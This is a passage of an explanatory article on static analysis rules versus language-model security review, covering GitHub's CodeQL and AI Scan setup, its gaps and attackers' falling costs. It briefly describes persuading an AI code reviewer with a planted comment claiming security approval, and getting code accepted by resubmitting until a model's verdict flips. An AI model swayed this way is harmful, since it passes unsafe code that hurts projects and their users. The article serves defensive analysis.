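A static analysis rule gives the same result on the same code every time. In Fort's test, one model judged the repaired FreeBSD function safe in two runs and vulnerable in the third. If such a verdict could block a code change, a programmer could sometimes get it accepted by resubmitting it. An engineer can also read a rule to see why it flagged the code, whereas a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict.

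Hand-built checks are usually much faster than language models. A keyword filter can check a message in a tiny fraction of a second, while Copilot's quickest review takes about four minutes. GitHub's password classifier, a small language model, checks a batch of possible secrets in under two milliseconds, but it is that fast because it does only one task.

Some hand-built tools can prove that a whole class of problem is absent. Formal verification can show mathematically, for instance, that a program never reads outside its permitted memory, whatever its input. A language model that reads the same program and finds nothing wrong offers no such guarantee. However, zkSecurity warns that people using formal verification can prove the wrong statement, leave out something an attacker controls, or connect the verified part to faulty code. Models can make verification cheaper by drafting the proofs.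 Ordinary software then checks every step and rejects faulty reasoning, but people still have to check that the proof addresses the right statement.

Rules also can't be persuaded. A comment such as "the security team has approved this query" might influence a language model, but it has no effect on a rule that checks for unsafe database queries. Attackers can still get past a rule by writing the query in a form it doesn't cover, a weakness that access policies don't have.

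### GitHub's combination of rules and models

GitHub's security checks show how a company can use both kinds of tool. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* describes the arrangement as of December 2026:

| Check | When it runs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | On code changes and existing code | Known flaw patterns in supported languages |
| AI Scan for pull requests | When someone proposes or updates a code change | Flaws in languages that CodeQL doesn't cover |
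| Standard AI Scan | When a developer starts it on existing code | Flaws in selected files and functions, within a time limit |
| Deep Scan, in private preview | On demand, for releases and audits | Flaws that need a longer search |

GitHub puts all the findings from existing code into one list and hides any AI scan result that CodeQL has already found. Developers don't have to read about the same problem twice, although agreement between the two tools might have helped them decide which warnings to trust.

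According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the model's findings carry an "AI" label and are only advisory, while a project can require developers to deal with CodeQL's findings before it accepts a change. This arrangement suits the tools' strengths, because a false alarm from the model takes some time to read but doesn't stop anyone's work, and nobody can get code accepted by misleading the model. GitHub does let its password classifier block code, but that classifier has a much narrower task, and developers can usually correct the problem quickly.

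GitHub has also made its AI scan less dependent on CodeQL. *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), from July, said the scan worked only if CodeQL was switched on. The later documentation says the scan runs even when CodeQL fails.

The combination still has gaps. The AI scan of pull requests runs only if the change includes a language that CodeQL doesn't cover. The web shop code that lacked an ownership check was in Python, which CodeQL covers, so a change containing only that code wouldn't trigger the AI scan, and CodeQL's standard rules would probably miss the flaw. A later scan of the existing code might catch it, if the scan selected the right file.

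The AI scan also skips changes that come from forks, which are separate copies of a project. Strangers normally contribute to open-source projects through forks, so the scan misses some of the code that most needs checking. Skipping forks does prevent strangers from running up the project's bill. GitHub charges for AI scans by use, and if a company reaches its spending limit, the scans stop producing findings until the company raises the limit or a new billing period begins.

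### Attackers' costs fall too

Attackers can buy the same searches. Suppose a thief could steal $50,000 from a small project but has a 5% chance of finding a way in. The attempt is worth $2,500 on average, which would justify spending $150 on a search but not $10,000 on an expert's time. Baird says attackers can scan many projects with AI, rank the possible flaws and check the most promising ones by hand.

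zkSecurity cites figures from the security company PeckShield that fit this pattern. PeckShield counted 16 hacks of cryptocurrency projects in January 2026 and a record 50 in August, but the losses in August were only about half those in July. In one attack earlier in the year, the thief took just five units of the cryptocurrency ether by exploiting a mistake that, according to zkSecurity, "a very simple prompt" detects. The counts don't prove that AI caused the increase, since they could also rise because there are more projects to attack or because PeckShield detects more of the attacks.

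A flaw that a company's auditor misses is more likely to cause a loss if attacks are cheap enough for hundreds of other people to look for it. This raises $L$, the average loss from a miss in the cost formula, so higher recall becomes worth paying for. Cheaper attacks also strengthen the case for access policies and other limits that protect a system even when its defenders haven't found the flaw.
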